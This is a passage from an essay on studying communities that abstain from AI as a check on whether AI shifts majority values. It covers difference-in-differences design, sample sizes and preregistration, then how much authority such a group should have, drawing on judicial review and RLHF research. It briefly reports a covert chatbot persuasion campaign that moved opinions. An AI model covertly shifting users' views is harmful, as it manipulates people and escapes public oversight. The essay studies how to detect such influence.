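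Vaesen, in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, objects that the model makes strong assumptions about how skill varies among learners and how selectively they choose whom to copy. In Henrich's version, everyone finds and copies the single best person. Deffner and colleagues report that tests of the link between population size and cultural complexity have given mixed results, both in real societies and in laboratories. They suggest that some tests may have failed to find a link because researchers counted people instead of estimating the effective population size.

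Tasmania is a single case, so nobody can separate the effect of its small population from everything else particular to the island. The model also fits values less well than toolmaking, because people don't agree on who has the best values to copy. But if isolation does push small groups in one direction, it will push all 25 communities that way, and researchers could mistake the result for an effect of AI on everyone else. They can guard against this by also studying small, secluded communities that do use AI, where any change due to size or seclusion should also appear.

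### Comparing changes instead of levels

The basic remedy is to measure both groups before exposure begins and then compare how much each has changed. Statisticians call this difference in differences:

estimated effect of AI = (users after − users before) − (holdouts after − holdouts before).

Suppose that before AI, future users rate grown children's duty to their parents at 40 on a 100-point scale and future holdouts rate it at 55. Ten years later the users are at 52 and the holdouts at 60. The users rose by 12 points and the holdouts by 5, so the estimated effect of AI is a rise of 7 points. Someone who saw only the later survey might conclude that AI weakens the sense of duty, because users are still 8 points below holdouts. Comparing changes also removes the effect of self-selection, provided that it shifted a group's answers by the same amount in both surveys.

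The calculation depends on an assumption called parallel trends, which here means that without AI the users would also have risen by 5 points. Researchers can't observe that outcome, but they can check whether the two groups were changing at the same rate before AI. If future users had already been gaining 2 points more than future holdouts in each decade before AI, the estimate should probably fall from 7 to 5. This check needs at least two surveys from before exposure, and three or more would be better. It can't rule out a later event that affects only one group, such as a recession that closes Amish workshops and spares office workers.

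For communities that already use chatbots, the earlier surveys would have to date from before late 2022. Researchers can survey a congregation that still forbids AI now, and continue if it later changes its rules. Congregations that allow AI at different times are especially useful, because if views in each one shift soon after its own decision, a national event is an unlikely cause. A congregation may also allow AI because its members' views were already changing, in which case the shift should begin before the decision.

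Which group appears to have changed more can depend on the scale. Suppose agreement rises from 50% to 60% among users and from 80% to 88% among holdouts. Users changed more in percentage points, with a rise of 10 compared with 8 for holdouts. But the odds of agreement (the number who agree for each one who disagrees) rose more among holdouts, by 83% compared with 50% for users. Neither scale is wrong, so researchers have to choose one before they see the answers.

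Researchers should also choose communities that differ from one another. An Amish district, a Hasidic neighbourhood and a group of secular households have few influences in common, so an outside event is less likely to move all of them together. But a secular household is a poor match for a Hasidic AI user. Researchers can therefore pair each holdout community with a similar one that uses AI, compare changes within each pair, and check whether the differences run in the same direction across pairs. If AI has no effect and each of eight independent pairs is equally likely to differ in either direction, the chance that all eight differ in a direction predicted beforehand is 1 in 256. Pairs that share a newspaper or a religious leader are not independent, so the same result from them would be much weaker evidence.

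### Whether the questions still mean the same

People can give different answers because they have come to understand the question differently. If a survey asks how important it is to have friends to confide in, some AI users may count a chatbot as a friend, so their rating could stay at 90 even as they stop confiding in people. An Amish respondent and an office worker may also understand "technology" or "hard work" differently, and translation into Pennsylvania Dutch or Yiddish can introduce further errors.

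Interviewers can find many of these problems by asking a few dozen people in each group to explain the question in their own words. They should repeat this every few years, because a word that meant the same to both groups in 2026 may not in 2036. A more formal check is whether answers that used to go together still do. If people who valued obedience also used to value tradition, and this is no longer true among users, either the meaning of one of the questions or the users' values may have changed. Researchers can find out which only through further interviews.

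Survey researchers also use short stories called anchoring vignettes. For example, every respondent reads that Anna asks her sister's advice before every large purchase, then rates how much Anna relies on others. If users rate her at 60 and holdouts at 50, the two groups are using the scale differently, and researchers can adjust each group's self-ratings to account for this. The vignettes have to test how respondents use words, not their moral judgement. If the question were whether Anna ought to rely on her sister, a 10-point gap could be the difference in values that the researchers are looking for.

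### Setting the alarm in advance

A study that asks enough questions will find a gap somewhere. Suppose researchers ask 20 questions every year for ten years and flag any difference that would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. Even if AI has no effect, they should expect about ten false alarms in 200 tests. If they can also choose afterwards which communities to include, or what size of gap counts as worrying, they can find apparent support for almost any conclusion.

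Researchers should preregister their plan by publishing it before they collect the answers. The plan should name the questions, the scale, the communities and the size of change that would count as an alarm. It should also state what will happen if a change reaches that size, so that a sponsor who dislikes the result can't quietly raise the threshold.

To keep the probability of any false alarm in the ten years near 5%, each test would need a threshold that chance alone crosses once in 4,000 tests. The observed difference would have to be at least 3.7 times its standard error (the typical size of its chance error), compared with about 2 times under the ordinary rule. Detecting an effect of a given size would then take about 2.6 times as many people.

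A cheaper arrangement has two stages. When a difference passes the ordinary 5% threshold, researchers run a second survey, and they raise the alarm only if the difference passes again in the same direction. Chance alone would then cause an average of one false alarm every 40 years instead of one a year. The second survey has to use other communities, because random drift is a real change in the first ones and surveying them again would only confirm it.

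The threshold should also allow for normal drift. With 25 communities of 150 people, random copying alone would typically move the average by 0.8 points in one generation and 1.6 in four. Researchers who treated a 1-point change as a warning sign would eventually flag random drift, no matter how many people they interviewed in each community.

### How many people it takes

In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, a covert chatbot campaign moved support for basic income by 1 point, and a single open conversation moved it by 21. A study could look for effects of these sizes with a yes-or-no question that splits people about evenly. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold, it would need about 3.92 / d² people in each group, where d is the difference as a fraction. That is about 39,000 people per group for 1 point and about 90 for 21 points. A graded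 scale would need fewer people, because a yes-or-no answer carries less information.

These figures assume that people answer independently, but members of one community share preachers, teachers and relatives. The correction is the same as for AI models that share errors. If m people come from each community and their answers have a correlation of ρ, the required number grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

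With 150 people from each community and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is about 8.5. At that correlation, the share answering yes typically differs from one community to another by about 11 points.

| Difference to detect | Independent people per group | People per group in communities of 150 | Communities per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 39,000 | 332,000 | 2,200 |
| 2 points | 9,800 | 83,000 | 550 |
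| 5 points | 1,570 | 13,300 | 88 |
| 10 points | 390 | 3,300 | 22 |
| 21 points | 90 | 750 | 5 |

The first row requires 332,000 holdouts. Elizabethtown College counted 421,200 Amish people, but so many of them are children that fewer than 332,000 are adults.

Interviewing fewer people in each community reduces the total number of interviews but requires more communities. With 20 people from each, detecting a 1-point difference would take about 77,000 people from more than 3,800 communities, and the Amish have only 3,285 districts. Interviewing more people in each community doesn't solve the problem, because with this correlation the study would still need at least about 1,960 communities.

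Following the same people over time can greatly reduce the number of people needed. Difference in differences requires twice as many people in each survey as the table shows if researchers interview new people every time, but only 40% as many if they return to the same people and the correlation between each person's earlier and later answers is 0.8. AI users are also easy to find, so researchers can interview many more of them than of holdouts, which cuts the number of holdouts needed by up to half. Together, these two methods would reduce 332,000 holdouts to about 66,000, still nearly one in six of all Amish people. This estimate rests on the assumption that changes in people's answers are no more alike within a community than the answers themselves, which may be optimistic if members change their minds together.

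### Which effects would show

A study with 25 holdout communities and 25 AI-using ones, each of 150 people, could reliably detect a difference of about 9 points from one-off surveys, or a somewhat smaller one by following the same people over time. It could detect an influence as strong as that of the open conversation about basic income, even after some leakage. Detecting a 5-point shift would take nearly 90 communities on each side, which would be a large but possible project. No holdout group that now exists could reveal a 1-point shift. Since a shift that small could still decide a close election, failing to find a difference would not show that AI's influence was harmless.

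Averages can also hide a change. If half of the users move up by 10 points and half move down by 10, the average stays the same. It can also stay the same if everyone moves towards the middle, as might happen when millions of people consult similar models. Researchers can look for these changes by comparing how the spread of answers changes in each group, but they have to plan for this from the start, and estimating the spread well usually takes more people than estimating an average.

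Slow effects are the hardest to judge. If AI moves users by half a point a year, the shift reaches 10 points after twenty years, large enough to detect with 25 communities. But at the German rate, the two groups could also move about 7 points apart for other reasons. The study might then report an effect of 17 points or of 3, depending on whether the other causes moved values in the same direction as AI or the opposite one. More interviews would not narrow that range, but adding secluded communities that use AI might, because they would share many of the other causes with the communities that don't.

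## What authority a small abstaining group should have

Suppose a well-run study finds that people who avoid AI still think grown children should look after their parents, while AI users have largely stopped thinking so. At one extreme, the study's sponsor could publish the result and do nothing more. At the other, a law could let the abstainers stop a government or an AI company from acting on the majority's new view.

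| Authority | What happens when the group disagrees | What would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Published evidence | Anyone may read it, and nobody has to respond | Honest measurement |
| Trigger for review | An official body must investigate and reply in public | A real chance that AI has distorted the majority's view |
| Share of training data | AI models lean towards the group's answers | Models that serve their users better as a result |
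| Vote | The group can tip a close decision | A claim to more say than other citizens have |
| Veto | The group can block a decision alone | Wrongly blocking a change does less harm than wrongly allowing one |

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman et al., 2024) sets out a similar scale for public participation in decisions about AI. At level 0 a company or government decides alone, at level 1 it hears advice, and at level 3 the public's decision binds it. Anthropic reached level 1 when it asked a roughly representative group of Americans to write principles for a model. Meta's Oversight Board is at level 4 for individual posts, where its decisions are binding, but it only advises on general policy.

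Ovadya and colleagues warn against giving more power to a process that is unrepresentative or easy to manipulate. A group of abstainers will usually be unrepresentative. Meta's Oversight Board is also unrepresentative, but its binding power covers only individual posts on Meta's platforms.

### How much a disagreement proves

Suppose AI has distorted the majority's view on 100 of 1,000 moral questions, meaning it has led people to opinions they would reject if they thought the matter through without AI. Suppose also that holdouts disagree with the majority on 80 of those 100 questions and on half of the other 900. Of the 530 disagreements, 80 involve a distortion, so a disagreement raises the chance of distortion from 10% to only about 15%.

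Now suppose several very different communities all disagree with the majority in the same direction, and that this would happen on only 5% of undistorted questions. There would then be 45 false alarms and 80 real ones, so the chance of distortion rises to 64%.

The second result, a 64% chance of distortion, depends on two generous assumptions. One is that all the communities would still disagree with the majority on 80% of the distorted questions. If there are five communities, and each independently has an 80% chance of disagreeing, all five will disagree only 33% of the time, and the chance of distortion when they do is 42%. The other assumption is that the communities are unlike one another. If all of them are religious and conservative, they may disagree with the majority together on 20% of the undistorted questions, which lowers the chance of distortion from 64% to 31%. Researchers can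 reduce such false alarms by counting only gaps that have opened or widened since people began to use AI.

A 15% chance of distortion can be enough to justify an inquiry. At that chance, an inquiry that costs $1 million and would reliably find and correct the distortion is worth holding if the distortion would do more than about $7 million of harm. A veto needs much stronger evidence, because even at a 64% chance of distortion, holdouts who used a veto would block slightly more than one sound change for every two distorted ones.

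### Alarms that leave the decision to others

Publishing the group's answers needs little justification, because readers can give them as much weight as they like. A power to trigger a review would give the group more authority, and British law offers a model. *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (Waldron, 2006) distinguishes strong judicial review, in which courts can refuse to apply a law that violates rights, from weak review, in which they cannot. Under Britain's weak form, courts may declare a law incompatible with human rights. The law stays in force, even for the people who brought the case, but a minister may then use a fast procedure to change it.

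An alarm from holdouts could work in much the same way. A named body would have to investigate by a fixed date and publish its findings, but the alarm itself would change no law or model. The law could also impose a short delay. Fishkin (2018), in *Random Assemblies for Lawmaking?*, mentions the British House of Lords as a chamber that can hold up a proposal for reconsideration. If an AI company planned to retrain its models on the public's new view of family duty, an alarm could delay the retraining by three months.

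### A share of the training data

Giving the group a share of the training data is a bigger step, because it changes the answers models give everyone. In ordinary preference training, a group's influence grows with its share of the data. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, simulated 60 raters who wanted concise, detailed or technical answers. A single model trained on all their choices matched the choices of the best-served group 56% of the time and those of the other two about 41%. Separate models for each cluster of similar preferences matched each group's choices more than 63% of the time. The simulation is weak evidence about real systems, because it was tiny and the single model did worse overall than chance.

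Methods designed to protect minorities may not help very small groups. One such method trains a model to satisfy whichever group it serves worst. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) reports that, in a small experiment with film reviews, this method came close to treating two groups equally only when the minority made up about 20% of the population.

A developer could instead fix the group's share openly. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that lets a developer assign seats on an imaginary jury to people with chosen characteristics. Software predicts how each juror would judge a case and combines the predictions. Suppose holdouts have 3 of 12 seats and would rate an answer at 20, while the other jurors would rate it at 60. The jury's average is then 50, however rare holdouts are in the population.

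When people's answers affect the result, they have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose nine raters want a model to take a position of 60 and one wants 40. The average is 58, but the dissenter can pull it down to 54 by claiming to want 0. The median stays at 60 either way, so using it removes the reason to exaggerate, but also the dissenter's influence.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this conflict is general. In the worst case, one strategic rater can almost completely ruin the result of an existing training method. But any method that always makes honesty the best strategy achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the possible benefit to k raters. Their own median-based method does better under extra assumptions, but it makes honesty only approximately the best strategy. Exaggerated answers from a reference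 population would do further damage because researchers could no longer use them as evidence.

Adding a few answers written by abstainers to a dataset is easy to defend when they supply missing views. Giving abstainers a share of the dataset far above their share of the population is harder to justify. It gives them extra power over everyone who uses the model, so it needs the same kind of justification as giving them extra votes.

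### The case for letting a few people check the many

Democracies already give some unelected people power over majorities. Fallon (2008), in *The Core of an Uneasy Case for Judicial Review*, defends judges' power to strike down laws without assuming that judges understand rights better than legislators. He compares this power to the rule that American federal juries must be unanimous to convict. A majority vote would give more accurate verdicts overall, but the rule makes sense because convicting an innocent person is worse than freeing a guilty one. If violating a right is likewise worse than protecting it too much, it makes sense to let either a court or a legislature stop a law.

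A second veto can block more harmless laws as well as more harmful ones. Suppose two bodies each approve 20% of harmful laws and block 20% of harmless ones. If their errors are independent and both must approve a law, only 4% of harmful laws pass, but 36% of harmless ones fail. If both always make the same errors, the second body changes nothing.

Waldron opposes strong judicial review in societies with working democratic institutions and citizens who take rights seriously. He accepts that his argument may fail elsewhere, for instance where prejudice against a minority is widespread, but says that even there a court can help only if its judges do not share the prejudice. Independence matters so much to the case for holdouts for the same reason. If AI had shifted the values of voters, legislators and judges alike, none of them could easily correct the others, and people who had avoided AI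 might be the only ones unaffected. But someone would first have to show that AI had distorted the majority's view, and the holdouts' disagreement is not enough to show that.

Fallon's argument also depends on premises that are difficult to apply to holdouts. He assumes that courts notice some dangers legislatures miss, and holdouts may well notice things that AI users have come to take for granted. But he also assumes that passing laws threatens basic rights more than failing to pass them, and that too much protection does less harm than too little. A group that blocked a law giving girls equal schooling would violate rights by doing so. Fallon wants courts to do less where protecting one fundamental right means infringing another.

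Randomly chosen assemblies offer another precedent. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the Deliberative Poll, in which a random sample of citizens answers the same questions before and after studying and discussing an issue. His paper *Cristina Lafont's Challenge to Deliberative Minipublics* (2020) describes one held in Japan in 2011, when the government was considering private pension accounts. Support fell from 69% to 29% as participants recognised that they would bear the investment risk. The government eventually followed the same reasoning. Fishkin argues that the results of such a poll deserve consideration because they show what the whole public would think under good conditions.

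Fishkin's inference from a sample to the whole public works only if the sample is representative, and he says that unrepresentative samples reveal little about what everyone would think. This limits what holdouts such as the Amish, who were not chosen by lot, can show about what the public would think without AI. A random sample of citizens who agreed to give up AI for a year would have a better claim to speak for the public, although they would keep whatever they had already absorbed from AI.

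### Why being right would not be enough

The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to giving power even to a representative assembly, arguing that inserting small assemblies into political decisions would make the whole system less democratic. In Fishkin's account of her view, everyone who did not take part would have to defer blindly to people they may disagree with. He replies that they can examine the participants' reasons, as with the investment risk in Japan, so their deference need not be blind. That reply also supports publishing holdouts' reasons along with their answers. But if outsiders find the reasons convincing, they can act on them without giving the holdouts any power.

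The philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that people should have authority because they know better. Others would make this inference about holdouts, saying they deserve power if their values really are sounder. In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund answers a proposal to give economists more votes by asking, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" In his view, expertise justifies authority only if a wide range of reasonable people could accept the claim to expertise. A group chosen for one virtue may also share other traits that narrow its moral judgement, including some that nobody has thought to check.

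Some of those traits are already plain in abstaining groups, such as the strict gender roles and limited schooling of the Amish and the Satmar Rebbe's call to report AI users. Most people reject these attitudes to women, schooling and dissent for reasons unrelated to chatbots, and insulation from AI does not correct those attitudes.

Hutchinson (2008) doubts that anyone has reliable grounds for calling a decision about rights correct. If he is right, an abstaining group cannot claim authority because its values are better. It would instead need a fair claim to decide, and a few thousand self-selected people have no obvious claim to overrule millions.

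### Whether old values would block moral progress

In the 1960s the British Parliament liberalised abortion law, legalised homosexual conduct between consenting adults and abolished the death penalty for murder. Waldron cites these laws as evidence that elected majorities can extend other people's rights without help from judges. A conservative religious community with a veto would probably have blocked at least one of them. Courts have blocked laws in other fields, as when American courts struck down about 170 laws on labour relations and working conditions between 1880 and 1935.

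AI may make the problem worse if it sometimes changes people's minds for the better. Suppose a chatbot persuades millions of people, with sound arguments, that they have been treating farm animals cruelly. Holdouts who never hear the arguments will keep the old view, and the gap between the two groups will look just like one caused by manipulation. If the holdouts could enforce the old view, they would stop people from acting on something they had rightly learned. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of research, reports a related fear of "moral paralysis" when a small group determines a powerful AI's values.

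This is a strong objection to giving the group a veto or a large share of the training data. It is a much weaker objection to letting the group raise an alarm, which would start an inquiry without deciding its outcome. Investigators would ask whether AI caused the change, and then whether people still accept the new view after hearing the arguments for and against it from other people. In the farm animal case, investigators should find that the arguments hold up, and the change could stand.

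An alarm could also speed up moral progress. If AI assistants kept their users in old habits, as in Tomašev and colleagues' simulation of a sudden shock, abstainers might change their minds first. Researchers should therefore raise the alarm whichever group's views have changed.

Opponents of a reform could still use inquiries to delay it for years, claiming with each new alarm that the matter was unsettled. The rules could limit each question to one inquiry every five years unless new evidence appeared, and let reforms go ahead in the meantime. Any initial delay should be short and happen only once.

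### A veto over their own affairs

Abstainers have a much better claim to block decisions about their own lives. In 1938 the US Supreme Court suggested that prejudice against "discrete and insular minorities" might keep ordinary politics from protecting them. Waldron takes the phrase to mean groups that have too few interests in common with others to build coalitions, and accepts that such groups may need special protection. As everyone else comes to depend on AI, abstainers could become such a minority.

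That is a reason to let a community refuse AI tutors in its own schools, as long as the children still get a full education. It would also justify reserving seats for abstainers on a body that decides whether banks must keep human staff. Neither power would give them a say in how other people's chatbots are trained.

### Who would try to control the group

Whoever chooses the group can often determine its answers. On a question about gender roles, a conservative Amish district and the American queer artists who refuse AI would probably give opposite answers, though both abstain. A sponsor who could pick either group after seeing the question could get almost any result. To prevent this, the sponsor should publish a list of eligible communities, with rules for joining and leaving it, and choose from it at random before anyone writes the questions.

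Giving the group power could also attract people who want to use it for their own ends. In *Is Random Selection a Cure for the Ills of Electoral Representation?* (2020), Landa and Pevnick argue that lobbyists have had little reason to target Deliberative Polls because the results carry no authority. If randomly chosen citizens could make law, companies could reward helpful members with well-paid jobs afterwards, and members who accepted would not have to face voters. They therefore want such bodies to inform elected politicians without having authority over them.

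Suppose a group of 300 can block, by majority vote, a rule that would cost a company $1 billion. The company could pay 151 members $1 million each and still be $849 million better off. It might not need to pay them at all if it could influence a newspaper or preacher they trusted. Outsiders would struggle to detect either, for the same reason that Christiano's separated groups would struggle to trust one another when they met again.

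Rotating the members would create another problem. Landa and Pevnick point out that people who serve briefly depend on permanent staff for information, while special interests have more time to win over people who serve longer. An established community is especially exposed to the second risk, because lobbyists know years in advance whom to befriend.

The people who interpret the results also have power, because they decide whether a gap is large enough to matter and whether AI is the likely cause. Bagg's *Sortition as Anti-Corruption* proposes limiting this kind of discretion with juries of citizens chosen by lot. Jurors would serve for a few days or weeks, hear advocates for both sides and answer a narrow yes-or-no question about whether officials had favoured a private interest. Depending on the case, they could overturn the officials' decision or only start a further review. Bagg thinks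 such juries would be harder to manipulate than a randomly chosen legislature, whose open-ended work allows the staff who brief its members to steer them.

A similar jury could decide whether an alarm deserved a full inquiry. One advocate would argue that AI had probably caused the gap, and the other would argue that ordinary drift or self-selection explained it. Most jurors would be AI users and might share any distortion AI had caused, so the organisers should ask them only what the evidence shows about the cause, not which group's values are better.

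Even if a group can only raise an alarm, a company may want to keep it silent. Several communities with separate sponsors would be harder to silence than one. The rules could require an inquiry whenever most of these communities diverged from the AI-using majority in the same direction, so that a company that had bribed one could not stop the rest from raising the alarm.
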